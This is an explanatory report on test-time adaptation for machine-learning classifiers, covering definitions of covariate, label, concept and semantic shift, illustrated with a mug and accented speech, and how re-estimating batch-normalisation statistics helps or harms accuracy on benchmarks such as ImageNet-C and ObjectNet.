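# Semantic and covariate shift: when test-time adaptation helps a model and when it harms it

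## Distribution shift and test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation methods adjust a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, guided only by the unlabelled inputs it receives. Researchers developed them because models often do much worse on data that differ from their training set. Adaptation sometimes recovers a good part of the lost accuracy and sometimes destroys what remained, depending partly on how the new data differ from the training data.

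Most of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input x, such as a photograph, and return a probability for each class y on a fixed list. For a model that recognises household objects, the list might include mug, kettle and hammer. Its developers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until it gives the correct class a high probability on average. The trained model estimates P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and is reliable only for images like those in the training set. Training doesn't require the model to use the same features a person would. If most hammers in the training photographs lie on workbenches, the presence of a workbench raises the predicted probability of "hammer", and a hammer on a bed gets a lower probability without it.

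ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs, shows roughly how much accuracy models can lose under distribution shift. Crowd workers photographed everyday objects against varied backgrounds, at odd rotations and from unusual viewpoints. Its creators first reported that leading models scored some 40 to 45% lower on it than on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Models did around 20 to 30% better when given the object cut out of its scene, according to the reanalysis in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), so clutter explains part of the loss. Newer models lose less. A classifier built on the image model in *DINOv3* (2025) scores 88.4% on ImageNet's validation images and 79.0% on ObjectNet. The comparison is rough because only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories also occur in ImageNet, as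 *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) notes.

New photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once, so researchers study one change at a time with a corruption benchmark, made by damaging every image in an existing test set with a known algorithm and keeping the labels. The usual choice is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 75 damaged copies of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (such as Gaussian noise, which imitates low light), blur, weather (such as fog and frost) and digital damage (such as JPEG compression). The benchmark's summary score divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, so that easy and hard corruptions count equally. Lower scores are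 better.

Papers on adaptation often give plain error or accuracy at the highest severity instead. At that severity, the damage varies widely by type of corruption. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, misclassifies 97.8% of images with Gaussian noise but 41.1% of those with altered brightness. Its error on undamaged images is about 24%. Corruption also lowers the accuracy of models with far broader training. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a blur like frosted glass cut one such classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 25.5% on average under corruption, according to *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang,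 Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Formally, the training data and the test data each come from a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs and labels, and distribution shift means that the two distributions differ. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The standard names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays fixed. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) sets out this scheme, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also uses it.

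In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The household model was trained on daylight photographs and now receives pictures from a dim kitchen. A mug in the dark still has the label "mug", so the true rule from image to label is the same, but the model has only an approximation of that rule, which its developers never fitted to images like these. A pencil drawing of a mug also fits this definition, because its label is still "mug" even though it lacks most of the colour and texture of a photograph. Researchers disagree over whether the word "semantic" fits the drawing or only objects whose class is missing from the model's list.

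In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. For example, when a model moves from a hardware shop to a home, hammers become rare and mugs common, but both look the same as before. This matters most for ambiguous images. Suppose a photograph shows only a wooden handle, and hammers and ladles are equally likely to produce such a picture. If the two classes were equally common in training, the right answer was 50% for each. If ladles are now nine times as common as hammers, the probability of a ladle is 90% by Bayes' rule, so a model that still returns 50% is wrong.

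Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input has a different correct label. For example, the shop may decide that a cup with a lid, previously labeled "mug", is now a "flask". In pure concept shift, P(x) does not change, so a method that receives only photographs cannot detect the shift or correct for it.

Both surveys list a fourth type, conditional shift, in which P(y) stays the same but P(x|y) changes. For example, the kettles in training might be stove-top models and the new ones electric. The dim kitchen also fits this definition, so the categories overlap in practice. Most work on test-time adaptation assumes covariate shift.

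### What a method receives and what it may change

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, gave the setting its usual form under the name "fully test-time adaptation". The method starts from a source model, meaning the trained model before any adaptation. It has no labels for the new data and no access to the training data, which the developer may have withheld for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit. Inputs arrive in batches, commonly of 64 images in experiments on ImageNet, and the model must return predictions as they come. Where the method updates parameters θ, it usually takes a small step after each batch x_t:

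θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇L(x_t; θ_t)

Here α is the step size and L is the loss, a number that the update is meant to reduce. In ordinary training, L measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels. At test time there are no labels, so L has to be computed from the inputs and the model's own outputs. Much of the research aims to find a loss that falls when accuracy rises.

Neighbouring settings differ mainly in the data they need.

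| Setting | Data it needs | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples from the new conditions | Before the model goes back into use |
| Domain adaptation | The labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, together | Before use |
| Test-time training | The labelled training data for a modified training run, then unlabelled test inputs | During use |
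| Fully test-time adaptation | The source model and unlabelled test inputs | During use |

Fine-tuning with labels can in principle handle any of the shifts above, including concept shift, because the labels show what has changed. Domain adaptation has no labels for the new data but can compare it directly with the old data, while fully test-time adaptation has neither the labels nor the old data.

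Test-time adaptation methods differ in what they change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists normalisation layers, prompts (text or learned vectors that accompany the input), small added modules, the inputs themselves, an external memory and all of the model's parameters. Normalisation layers are the oldest target and still a common one.

An image network computes many channels at each layer, and each channel records how strongly some learned pattern appears across the image. A normalisation layer puts each channel on a standard scale. It subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

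x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Most early adaptation methods rely on batch normalisation, which computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from each batch during training and stores running averages of them for use at test time. These averages describe the training data. Suppose an edge-detecting channel had mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in daylight photographs, and its mean drops to 2 in a dim kitchen. The layer still subtracts 5 and divides by 2, so its standardised values now average −1.5, while the layers above it were fitted to values averaging 0. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, avoid this particular mismatch because they use layer normalisation, which works within a single input and stores no averages from training.

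Prediction entropy is the other quantity that recurs throughout the literature. It measures how spread out the model's probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With four classes, a model that puts all its probability on one class has entropy 0, and one that gives each class 25% has the maximum, about 1.39. Probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% give about 0.43. Entropy is appealing because calculating it requires no labels, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. On average, though, lower entropy goes with lower error. Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions had lower error on a corrupted set of small images, and that entropy rose with the severity of the corruption.

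There are four main families of method. Statistics adaptation replaces the stored μ and σ with values from the test data. Entropy minimisation updates the model so that its predictions become more confident; Tent, the standard method, re-estimates μ and σ and then adjusts only γ and β, under 1% of the parameters. Self-supervised test-time training adds a second task to the original training that needs no human labels, such as predicting the angle by which an image is rotated. It then continues training the shared layers on that task with the test inputs. The fourth family leaves the parameters alone and changes only the predictions or a stored memory. Two examples for CLIP are TDA, which stores features of confidently classified test images and compares each new image with them, and ZERO, which takes a vote over altered copies of the same image.

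Experiments also differ in how much test data the method has at once and when the model returns to its original state. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish adapting to a single batch or image in isolation, adapting to a stream in which each batch appears once and earlier batches inform later ones, and adapting to the whole unlabelled test set over several passes before predicting anything. The third is also known as source-free domain adaptation. Very small batches are a problem for methods that depend on batch normalisation. When Niu, Wu and colleagues ran Tent on single images with heavy Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 0.1%, compared with 2.2% for the unadapted model. Keeping a sliding window of the last 32 images raised Tent's accuracy to 28.1%.

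The same experiments compared three regimes for resetting the model. Tent's error on heavy Gaussian noise was 85.4% when the model returned to its source state after every batch, compared with 97.8% without adaptation. The error fell to 71.6% when the model kept its updates through the whole noisy test set and only then reset, so accumulating updates can help. When the model never reset and went on from one corruption to the next, its accuracy fell to 0% after the first three types.

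Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, proposed the compromise of restoring the source model every 1,000 batches, which did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods they compared it with. But accuracy drops right after each reset, as *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out, and someone has to choose the interval. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that a fixed interval suits only benchmarks in which conditions change on schedule, and proposes resetting when the model's predictions begin to concentrate on a few classes.

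### Help, harm and forgetting

Adaptation helps a model when it raises accuracy above that of the source model on the same test inputs, and harms it when it lowers accuracy. This is a modest standard, since a model can meet it and still perform poorly. Press and colleagues found that statistics adaptation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 31.5% on a long sequence of the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, but the same architecture reaches about 76% on undamaged images.

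The same test-time adaptation method can help a model under one shift and harm it under another. Wang and colleagues applied Tent to a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers, and its error on handwritten digits fell from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass through the test data. In the opposite direction, from handwriting to house numbers, Tent increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Huang and colleagues report a similar split for CLIP. The BCA method had an average accuracy of 57.6% on four ImageNet variants that include sketches and artistic renderings, against 57.2% for the unadapted model. On corrupted images, its accuracy was 3.9%, against 25.5% for the unadapted model.

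Whether adaptation helps can also depend on how long the experiment runs. ETA, a refinement of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive inputs, reached 43.8% accuracy on the sequence where the source model had 18.0%. Press and colleagues then built a stream ten times as long, with 7.5 million images and one corruption fading into another. At its medium difficulty, ETA ended with an average accuracy of 1.1%, against 17.3% for the source model. They call any fall below the source model "collapse", but the word is more useful for a narrower failure, in which continued adaptation leads the model to assign nearly every input to one or a few classes. A model can fall a few points below the source model without this happening.

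Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on the original training domain after adaptation. It is separate from harm, since the household model might improve in the dim kitchen but do worse than before once someone turns on the light. Niu, Wu and colleagues tested for forgetting by adapting a model to corrupted images and then measuring its accuracy on the clean ImageNet validation set. The model adapted with Tent was consistently less accurate there than the original. Their own method, EATA, penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most to the original task, and it kept clean accuracy close to the starting value even without resets. Maharana and colleagues also count accuracy lost on earlier test conditions as forgetting, though they note that most methods mainly try to preserve the source model's abilities.

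## What "semantic shift" and "covariate shift" mean

"Semantic shift" has at least four meanings in machine-learning research, and the pencil drawing of a mug gets opposite labels under two of them. "Covariate shift" is defined more consistently, but the definition fits both the drawing and the dim kitchen, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

### Competing definitions

Kerssies, Kılıçkaya and Vanschoren (2022), in *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts*, distinguish two kinds of shift. In a contextual shift, the object stays the same but its surroundings change, such as the lighting. In a semantic shift, the relevant part of the image itself changes, as when a drawing replaces a photograph. Their contextual images came from CORe50, a set of 50 household objects, each filmed in someone's hand in 11 settings with different backgrounds and lighting.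 For semantic shift, they used a cleaned portion of DomainNet whose 126 classes all appear as photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. The adaptation methods they tested gained more on the contextual shifts.

Researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection use "semantic" differently. They want a system to notice inputs unlike its training data, usually so that it can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) call a shift semantic when the input belongs to a class missing from the training data. They call it "non-semantic" when the class is known but its presentation is new, as in a cartoon or sketch. They also used DomainNet, dividing its classes into two groups and treating only photographs from the first group as familiar. A sketch of a first-group object was therefore a non-semantic shift, though Kerssies and colleagues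 would call the same change semantic.

Most later work on detection agrees with Hsu and colleagues. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists changes of style under covariate shift. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (2023) treats sketches of dogs and elephants as known classes in a new style, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) does the same for changes of style in text. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) uses a strict version, in which the test and training sets share no labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a sketch of an unknown object has both. Dividing the shifts this way is practical because a good classifier should still recognise the sketched mug but return no label for an object whose class it doesn't know.

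Some recent surveys widen the term again. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define semantic shift as any change in P(y|x), which includes both new classes and concept shift. Their example is a classifier of dogs and cats that is shown a fox. The example doesn't fit the formula well, because foxes never occurred in training and so there was no old rule for labelling them. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term for changes over time in the distribution of labels, covering both label shift and concept shift. One of the causes they list is a change in camera angle, which Kerssies and colleagues would probably count as contextual.

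Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, describe semantic shift as a change in P(y). They mean that unseen classes appear, but the formula also covers label shift, such as mugs becoming more common and hammers rarer. They classify ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, as covariate shift. Maharana and colleagues avoid the overlap with label shift by treating semantic shift as a fifth type, limited to unseen classes, which they leave out of their survey.

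"Covariate shift" has also been defined inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected definitions from the literature. In several, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed, but in one P(y|x) changes, and another paper gave two definitions that weren't equivalent. It called the inconsistent terminology "a disservice to the field". The version with a fixed P(y|x) is now the usual one, though people still apply it loosely. The University of Pennsylvania course notes *distribution shift* give two examples of covariate shift, a move between photographs, paintings and clip art, and a move from 50% dogs to 90% dogs. Most authors would call the second label shift.

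### Why the formal definition is too broad

The pencil drawing counts as covariate shift because its label is unchanged. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses almost the same case as its main example, in which a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them.

The definition also doesn't specify how much a model's accuracy drops. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) warns that a learned rule may need adapting even when P(y|x) is fixed. With limited examples, training may favour simple functions that fit well only where training inputs are common. For example, a household model might learn that a glossy highlight on a curved side means "mug", a rule that works on daylight photographs but fails on pencil drawings.

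The standard statistical remedy for covariate shift has the same blind spot. As Dive into Deep Learning explains, one can retrain with each training example weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of that input under the new conditions and q its density in training. Inputs that were rare in training but are common now count for more. If an input could not have occurred in training at all, q(x) is 0 and the weight would have to be infinite. A model trained only on photographs has no sketches to weight up. (The remedy needs labelled training data in any case, so it isn't available at test time.)

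Considering causation doesn't separate the drawing from the dim photograph either. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether there is credit card fraud. Where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, they count a change in P(x|y) with P(y) fixed as concept shift. Object recognition arguably fits this second case, because the mug in front of the camera causes the picture to look as it does. On that reading, both the drawing and the dim photograph are concept shifts. Dive into Deep Learning, however, says the covariate assumption holds in either causal direction if every input has exactly one right label, in which case both are covariate shifts.

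The two do come apart if one asks which features have changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) comes close to this with a definition for text classifiers. Let φ(x) be the discriminative features of an input, meaning those that tell the classes apart. A shift is semantic when their distribution changes:

p_train(φ(x)) ≠ p_test(φ(x))

The paper's experiments applied the formula to unknown classes. In one, the familiar data were HuffPost news items from the five most frequent categories, and the shifted data came from the other 36. But the formula also fits the drawing of the mug, since the drawing has pencil lines where the photograph has a rim and a handle. It also wrongly fits a case where mugs look the same as before but become more common, because handles become more common too.

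Comparing within each class removes that problem. A semantic shift in the narrower sense is a change in P(φ(x)|y) for classes on the model's list, while a nuisance shift leaves P(φ(x)|y) unchanged and changes other features of the input. This distinction works only if φ describes features like "has a curved handle". If φ were the raw pixel values, every change in the input would count as semantic, even dimmer light.

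### A mug under four changes

Suppose a model classifies household objects as mug, kettle, flask or hammer. A photo of a mug in a dim kitchen still shows the handle, rim and hollow body, and brightening the whole picture would restore most of the original without any knowledge of mugs. In a pencil drawing of the mug, a pair of curved lines stands for the handle, and the glaze, colour and shading are gone. No overall adjustment could restore them, because filling them in requires knowing what mugs look like. A person would still readily label both pictures "mug".

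If the photograph instead shows a corkscrew, no label on the list is right. The model must divide its probability among mug, kettle, flask and hammer, so its top answer is wrong however it adapts. Relabelling the lidded cup as a "flask" is a concept shift, because it changes the correct answer but not the image. Dive into Deep Learning gives the real example of names for soft drinks, which vary by region across the United States.

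| Change | Kerssies and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues | Tamang and colleagues | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in dim light | Contextual | Non-semantic | Covariate | Nuisance shift |
| Pencil drawing of the mug | Semantic | Non-semantic | Covariate | Semantic shift |
| Corkscrew | No term | Semantic | Semantic | Unknown class |
| Lidded cup becomes "flask" | No term | No term | Semantic | Concept shift |

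### A spoken word under three changes

Speech recognition raises a difficulty that the mug example doesn't. Suppose a system has to transcribe "caught", and everyone in its training recordings pronounced it differently from "cot".

Traffic noise adds sound on top of the word. The speaker's consonants and vowel stay the same, and the noise is unrelated to which word was spoken, so this is a nuisance shift. Now suppose the street is quiet but the speaker has an unfamiliar accent. They pronounce "caught" with a vowel that no one in the training recordings used, though it still differs from their vowel in "cot". The vowel is much of what distinguishes the two words. The accent therefore changes the sounds that identify the label "caught" without changing the label, which makes it a semantic shift, like the drawing.

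A third speaker pronounces "cot" and "caught" alike, as in most Canadian, Scottish and Indian English. Suppose this speaker uses, for both words, the vowel that the training speakers used only for "cot". In training, a recording with that vowel was almost certainly "cot". From this speaker it could be either word, so by Bayes' rule the probability of each depends only on how common it is. If "caught" is three times as common as "cot", the right probability for "caught" is 75%. A system that keeps the old rule writes "cot" every time and is wrong three times out of four. P(y|x) has changed for the same sound, which is concept shift.

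An accent therefore causes concept shift when its version of one sound matches what used to be a different sound. When the new pronunciation matches only sounds that had no meaning before, no old answer becomes wrong and the formal definition of covariate shift still holds. Research on human listeners treats accents similarly. *Recognizing Speech in a Novel Accent* (2013) models a listener who starts with a probability distribution over sounds for each phoneme (a basic unit of speech such as a vowel). The listener first assumes that the speaker's sounds are close to their own, then revises the distributions to suit the accent. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Processing Phonetic Variability Between Talkers* cites many studies showing that people adjust how they map sounds to phonetic categories for individual talkers.

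The concept shift is only partial, because the accent doesn't turn most words into homophones of other words, and because the change in P(y|x) depends on how much the input contains. A clip of one word may sound exactly like a training clip that had a different label. A whole sentence usually contains other signs of the accent, and its context helps too, since "I caught the bus" makes "cot" unlikely. If the recording is long enough to identify the accent, the same recording can't have two different right answers, and the shift is covariate again.

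Speech researchers generally don't make these distinctions. Liu, Huang and Wang (2023), in *Advancing Test-Time Adaptation in Wild Acoustic Test Settings*, list four sources of shift: changes of speaker, background noise, changes of pronunciation such as accent or singing, and changes in what people talk about. They write that the first three are "typically categorized as covariate shift" and that a change of subject matter is label shift. For whole utterances, this grouping is defensible under the formal definition, except where an accent merges sounds. But it puts traffic noise and accents in one category, although an accent changes the speech sounds themselves and traffic noise only masks them.

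What counts as a nuisance also depends on the task. A transcription system should produce the same text whatever the accent, but for an accent-recognition system the accent is the label. *Linguistic-Acoustic Similarity Based Accent Shift for Accent Recognition* (2022) describes an accent-recognition system that uses the text as an anchor to estimate how far the speech departs from native pronunciation, then classifies the accent from that departure together with the text. It reached 77.42% accuracy on the test set of a challenge in accented English. The nuisances in this task are the speaker's voice and the recording channel, which earlier models tended to overfit. Similarly, a program that sorts pictures into photographs and drawings should ignore what object they show, such as a mug.

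### A test for classifying a shift

Five questions sort most cases. Take them in order and stop at the first yes.

1. Is the correct label missing from the model's list? Then the input belongs to an unknown class.
2. Do the classes look or sound as they did in training, with only their frequencies changed? Then it is label shift.
3. Could the identical input have occurred in training with a different correct label? Then it is concept shift.
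4. Have the features that a competent person would point to as evidence for the label changed their form? Then it is semantic shift.
5. Has anything else about the inputs changed? Then it is nuisance shift.

From here on, this report uses "semantic shift" only as defined in question 4, which extends Kerssies and colleagues' definition to accents. Inputs from outside the list of classes are called "unknown classes", even where detection researchers use the term "semantic shift". "Covariate shift" keeps its formal meaning, so it includes both nuisance shift and semantic shift, as long as identical inputs keep their labels. Where researchers write "covariate shift" but test only noise, blur and weather, this report uses the narrower term "nuisance shift".

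Each part of a mixed shift needs its own answer. For the speaker who merges "cot" and "caught", those two words fall under question 3 and most others fall under question 4. Some cases are unclear even when the shift isn't mixed.

A model may use different features from the ones a person would point to. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on other images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. A person might call the change of texture a nuisance, but this detector used the texture to predict the label. Question 4 is based on the features a person would point to, so that a shift has the same name for every model. A nuisance shift can therefore remove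 everything a particular model relied on, and the name alone doesn't predict how much accuracy the model loses.

The distinction is also less clear when a shift is severe. A slightly dark photograph of a mug still shows the handle, but a completely black one doesn't. It seems best to still call this a nuisance shift, because the darkness has nothing to do with mugs, though taking question 4 literally, the evidence is gone. Hidden parts raise a similar problem. In CORe50 the hand covers part of the object, and a mug seen from directly above is mostly a circle. Its features could reasonably be described either as changed in form or as just out of sight.

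The same input can fall under either question 1 or question 4. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a "car" class that is mostly sedans in training and trucks in use. The trucks are a new form of a known class if the people running the model count trucks as cars, and an unknown class otherwise. The pictures alone can't determine which. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) also concludes that only the application can determine what is a domain and what is a class.

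The test also requires the correct labels, and a model in use has only the inputs. Standard detectors do little to distinguish the kinds of shift, because they reduce each input to a single outlier score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) compared such scores for several kinds of unfamiliar input, including flipped copies of known images and pictures of butterflies. The scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, but overlapped heavily across the different kinds of unfamiliar image. The paper also proves, under mild conditions, that for any single score, some different shifts produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

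## Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Statistics adaptation is the simplest kind of test-time adaptation because it replaces the stored means and variances and leaves the learned parameters unchanged. One can show mathematically that the shifts it undoes are the even ones, which alter every input in the same way. Both nuisance and semantic shifts can be even or uneven.

### What changes inside the layer

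*Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced the layer to speed up training. With it, a leading ImageNet classifier reached its previous accuracy in 7% of the training steps. During training the layer takes a batch of N images, each with H × W positions, and computes one mean and one variance for each channel:

μ = (1/NHW) Σ x

σ² = (1/NHW) Σ (x − μ)²

The sums run over every image in the batch and every position in the image. The layer outputs γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After training, the weights, γ, β and the running averages of μ and σ² stay fixed, so the model's output for an image doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

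Statistics adaptation recomputes μ and σ² from test images and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose the edge-detecting channel, which had mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in daylight photographs, has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the dim kitchen. An edge that produced 9 in daylight now produces 4. The stored statistics normalise this to (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5, which in daylight would have meant a weaker edge than average. The new statistics normalise it to (4 − 2)/1 = 2, the same as the daylight result of (9 − 5)/2.

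The original version, AdaBN, computes the statistics from all available images of the new domain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, hypothesising that a network's weights store information about labels and its normalisation statistics store information about the domain. As evidence, they showed that a linear classifier given only the means and variances in one layer could identify almost perfectly whether a batch of 64 images came from Caltech-256 or from a collection of Bing search results with the same classes. The gain in accuracy was small. On Office-31, which contains pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, a webcam and a better camera, AdaBN raised average accuracy over the six possible transfers between these sources from 75.5% to 76.7%, but lowered accuracy by up to half a point in three of them.

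Two groups tried the idea on corrupted images and got much larger gains. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recomputed the statistics for each test batch. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested a version often called BN-adapt on 25 models from a standard library, and all of them improved on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all five corruption severities, rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. More elaborate methods such as Tent now build on this step. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* found that its own method did worse when it used the training statistics instead.

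### The shift it undoes exactly

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, worked out when the replacement is perfect. Suppose a shift turns each value x in a channel into ax + b, with a above zero, and with the same a and b for every image and every position. The channel's mean becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation becomes aσ, so the layer with new statistics computes

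(ax + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ)/σ

a and b cancel, so the result is the same as for the original image. In the dim kitchen, a was 0.5 and b was −0.5. The values of a and b may differ between channels, because each channel has its own mean and variance.

Evenly dimmed light comes close to a shift that re-estimated statistics can fully correct. If dimming halves every pixel value in every picture, the change reaches each channel of the first convolution as a rescaling, perhaps with an offset, because the convolution computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. With re-estimated statistics, the first normalisation layer cancels this change, and later layers receive the same inputs as in daylight. A real camera in a dim room also adds noise, which rescaling cannot remove.

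Many other shifts roughly fit the formula. Burns and Steinhardt give the example of a channel that responds to green, in a model that uses green as evidence of a frog. If every image becomes greener, a somewhat green image is no longer evidence of a frog, though a very green one still is. Subtracting the new, higher mean accounts for this. Blur makes edges fainter, which moves the values of an edge-detecting channel towards zero. Dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation spreads them out again.

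The stretching also magnifies error when the fit is only rough. If the shift turns x into ax + b + e, where e is an error that varies from value to value, dividing by the smaller standard deviation multiplies e by roughly 1/a. In a channel that keeps a tenth of its original range, the error grows about tenfold. Burns and Steinhardt prove a bound on the remaining distortion in terms of the size of the error relative to a.

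### Accuracy before and after

Burns and Steinhardt applied AdaBN to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, computing the statistics from all the unlabelled images in each test set. On ImageNet-C they adapted to each corruption and severity separately and averaged the results, so their accuracy before adaptation is well above the 18% that the same architecture scores at the highest severity. They also used ImageNetV2, an attempt to repeat the original collection of ImageNet, and Stylized ImageNet, which changes the texture and style of ImageNet photographs in many ways. The table also includes the 2020 results for the same architecture, with error rates converted to accuracy.

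| Test set | What differs from training | Source model | New statistics | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing intended | 76.1% | 75.6% | Burns and Steinhardt |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital damage | 38.1% | 46.9% | Burns and Steinhardt |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | The same, mixed within each batch | 38.9% | 39.1% | Schneider and colleagues |
| Stylized ImageNet | Texture and style | 7.1% | 10.2% | Burns and Steinhardt |
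| ImageNet-R | Artistic renderings | 36.2% | 40.1% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation, viewpoint | 21.8% | 24.0% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 63.2% | 60.9% | Burns and Steinhardt |
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 62.0% | 58.3% | Nado and colleagues |

As a control, Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C, mixing corruptions and severities so that no single rescaling fitted a batch. The gain in accuracy almost vanished, although the images were as damaged as before. Nado and colleagues still found better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence was closer to its real accuracy, in batches with up to 19 kinds of corruption.

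On ImageNetV2 the training statistics are still accurate, so replacing them mostly adds error. Accuracy fell by two to four points in both measurements. Calibration again improved in Nado and colleagues' test, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrinking from 0.085 to 0.065. ImageNet-A is a harder set of ordinary photographs, which its makers chose because an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassified them. Re-estimating the statistics there changed the accuracy of a different network, DenseNet-121, from 1.80% to 1.87%.

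Burns and Steinhardt explain the pattern by distinguishing local image statistics from higher-level content. Local statistics are properties of small patches, such as grain, sharpness, colour and texture. ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, so most of their channels respond to local properties, and a change in these properties shifts the channel means and variances. Earlier work had shown that matching channel means and variances between two pictures transfers the style of one to the other. On this view, AdaBN in effect translates the test images' style back into that of the training images. A change in higher-level content, such as an odd viewpoint, may barely affect the channel statistics, because training never fitted any channel to it.

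Schneider and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own results. Correcting the statistics recovers so much accuracy on corrupted images that the features the model relies on must still be present. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the features themselves seem to be the problem.

The division between local and higher-level changes differs from the division between nuisance and semantic shift. Dim light, blur and untidy backgrounds are all nuisance shifts, but dim light and blur alter local statistics, while an untidy background leaves grain and sharpness unchanged. A painting of a mug changes both the local statistics and the form of the handle, and re-estimating the normalisation statistics can correct only the change in local statistics.

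Stylized ImageNet does not fit a simple rule, because it is at least partly a semantic shift and yet Burns and Steinhardt count it among the successes. Its images keep the object's outline but change the surface that helps to identify it. Re-estimation raised the model's accuracy from 7.1% to 10.2%, a relative gain of 43%, against 23% on ImageNet-C. This supports their account of style, but the relative gain is large mainly because the starting accuracy was so low. The absolute gain was 3.1 points, against 8.8 on ImageNet-C. Re-estimation recovered less than 5% of the 69 points the model had lost between ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet, against 23% of the loss on ImageNet-C. One likely reason for the small recovery is that Stylized ImageNet contains many styles, so no single mean and variance suits all its images.

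Re-estimating the statistics also has small effects on other collections of paintings and drawings. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that it raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on the 126-class part of DomainNet, compared with 13.5 points on the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C. On Office-Home, which has artistic images, clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 59.8% to 59.3%.

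### Shifts that differ between classes, positions or images

For a and b to cancel, every image and every position must shift in the same way. When they don't, the channel's mean and variance still change, and the method corrects for a rescaling that didn't happen. Burns and Steinhardt built small examples in which the source model does well until the method re-estimates its statistics.

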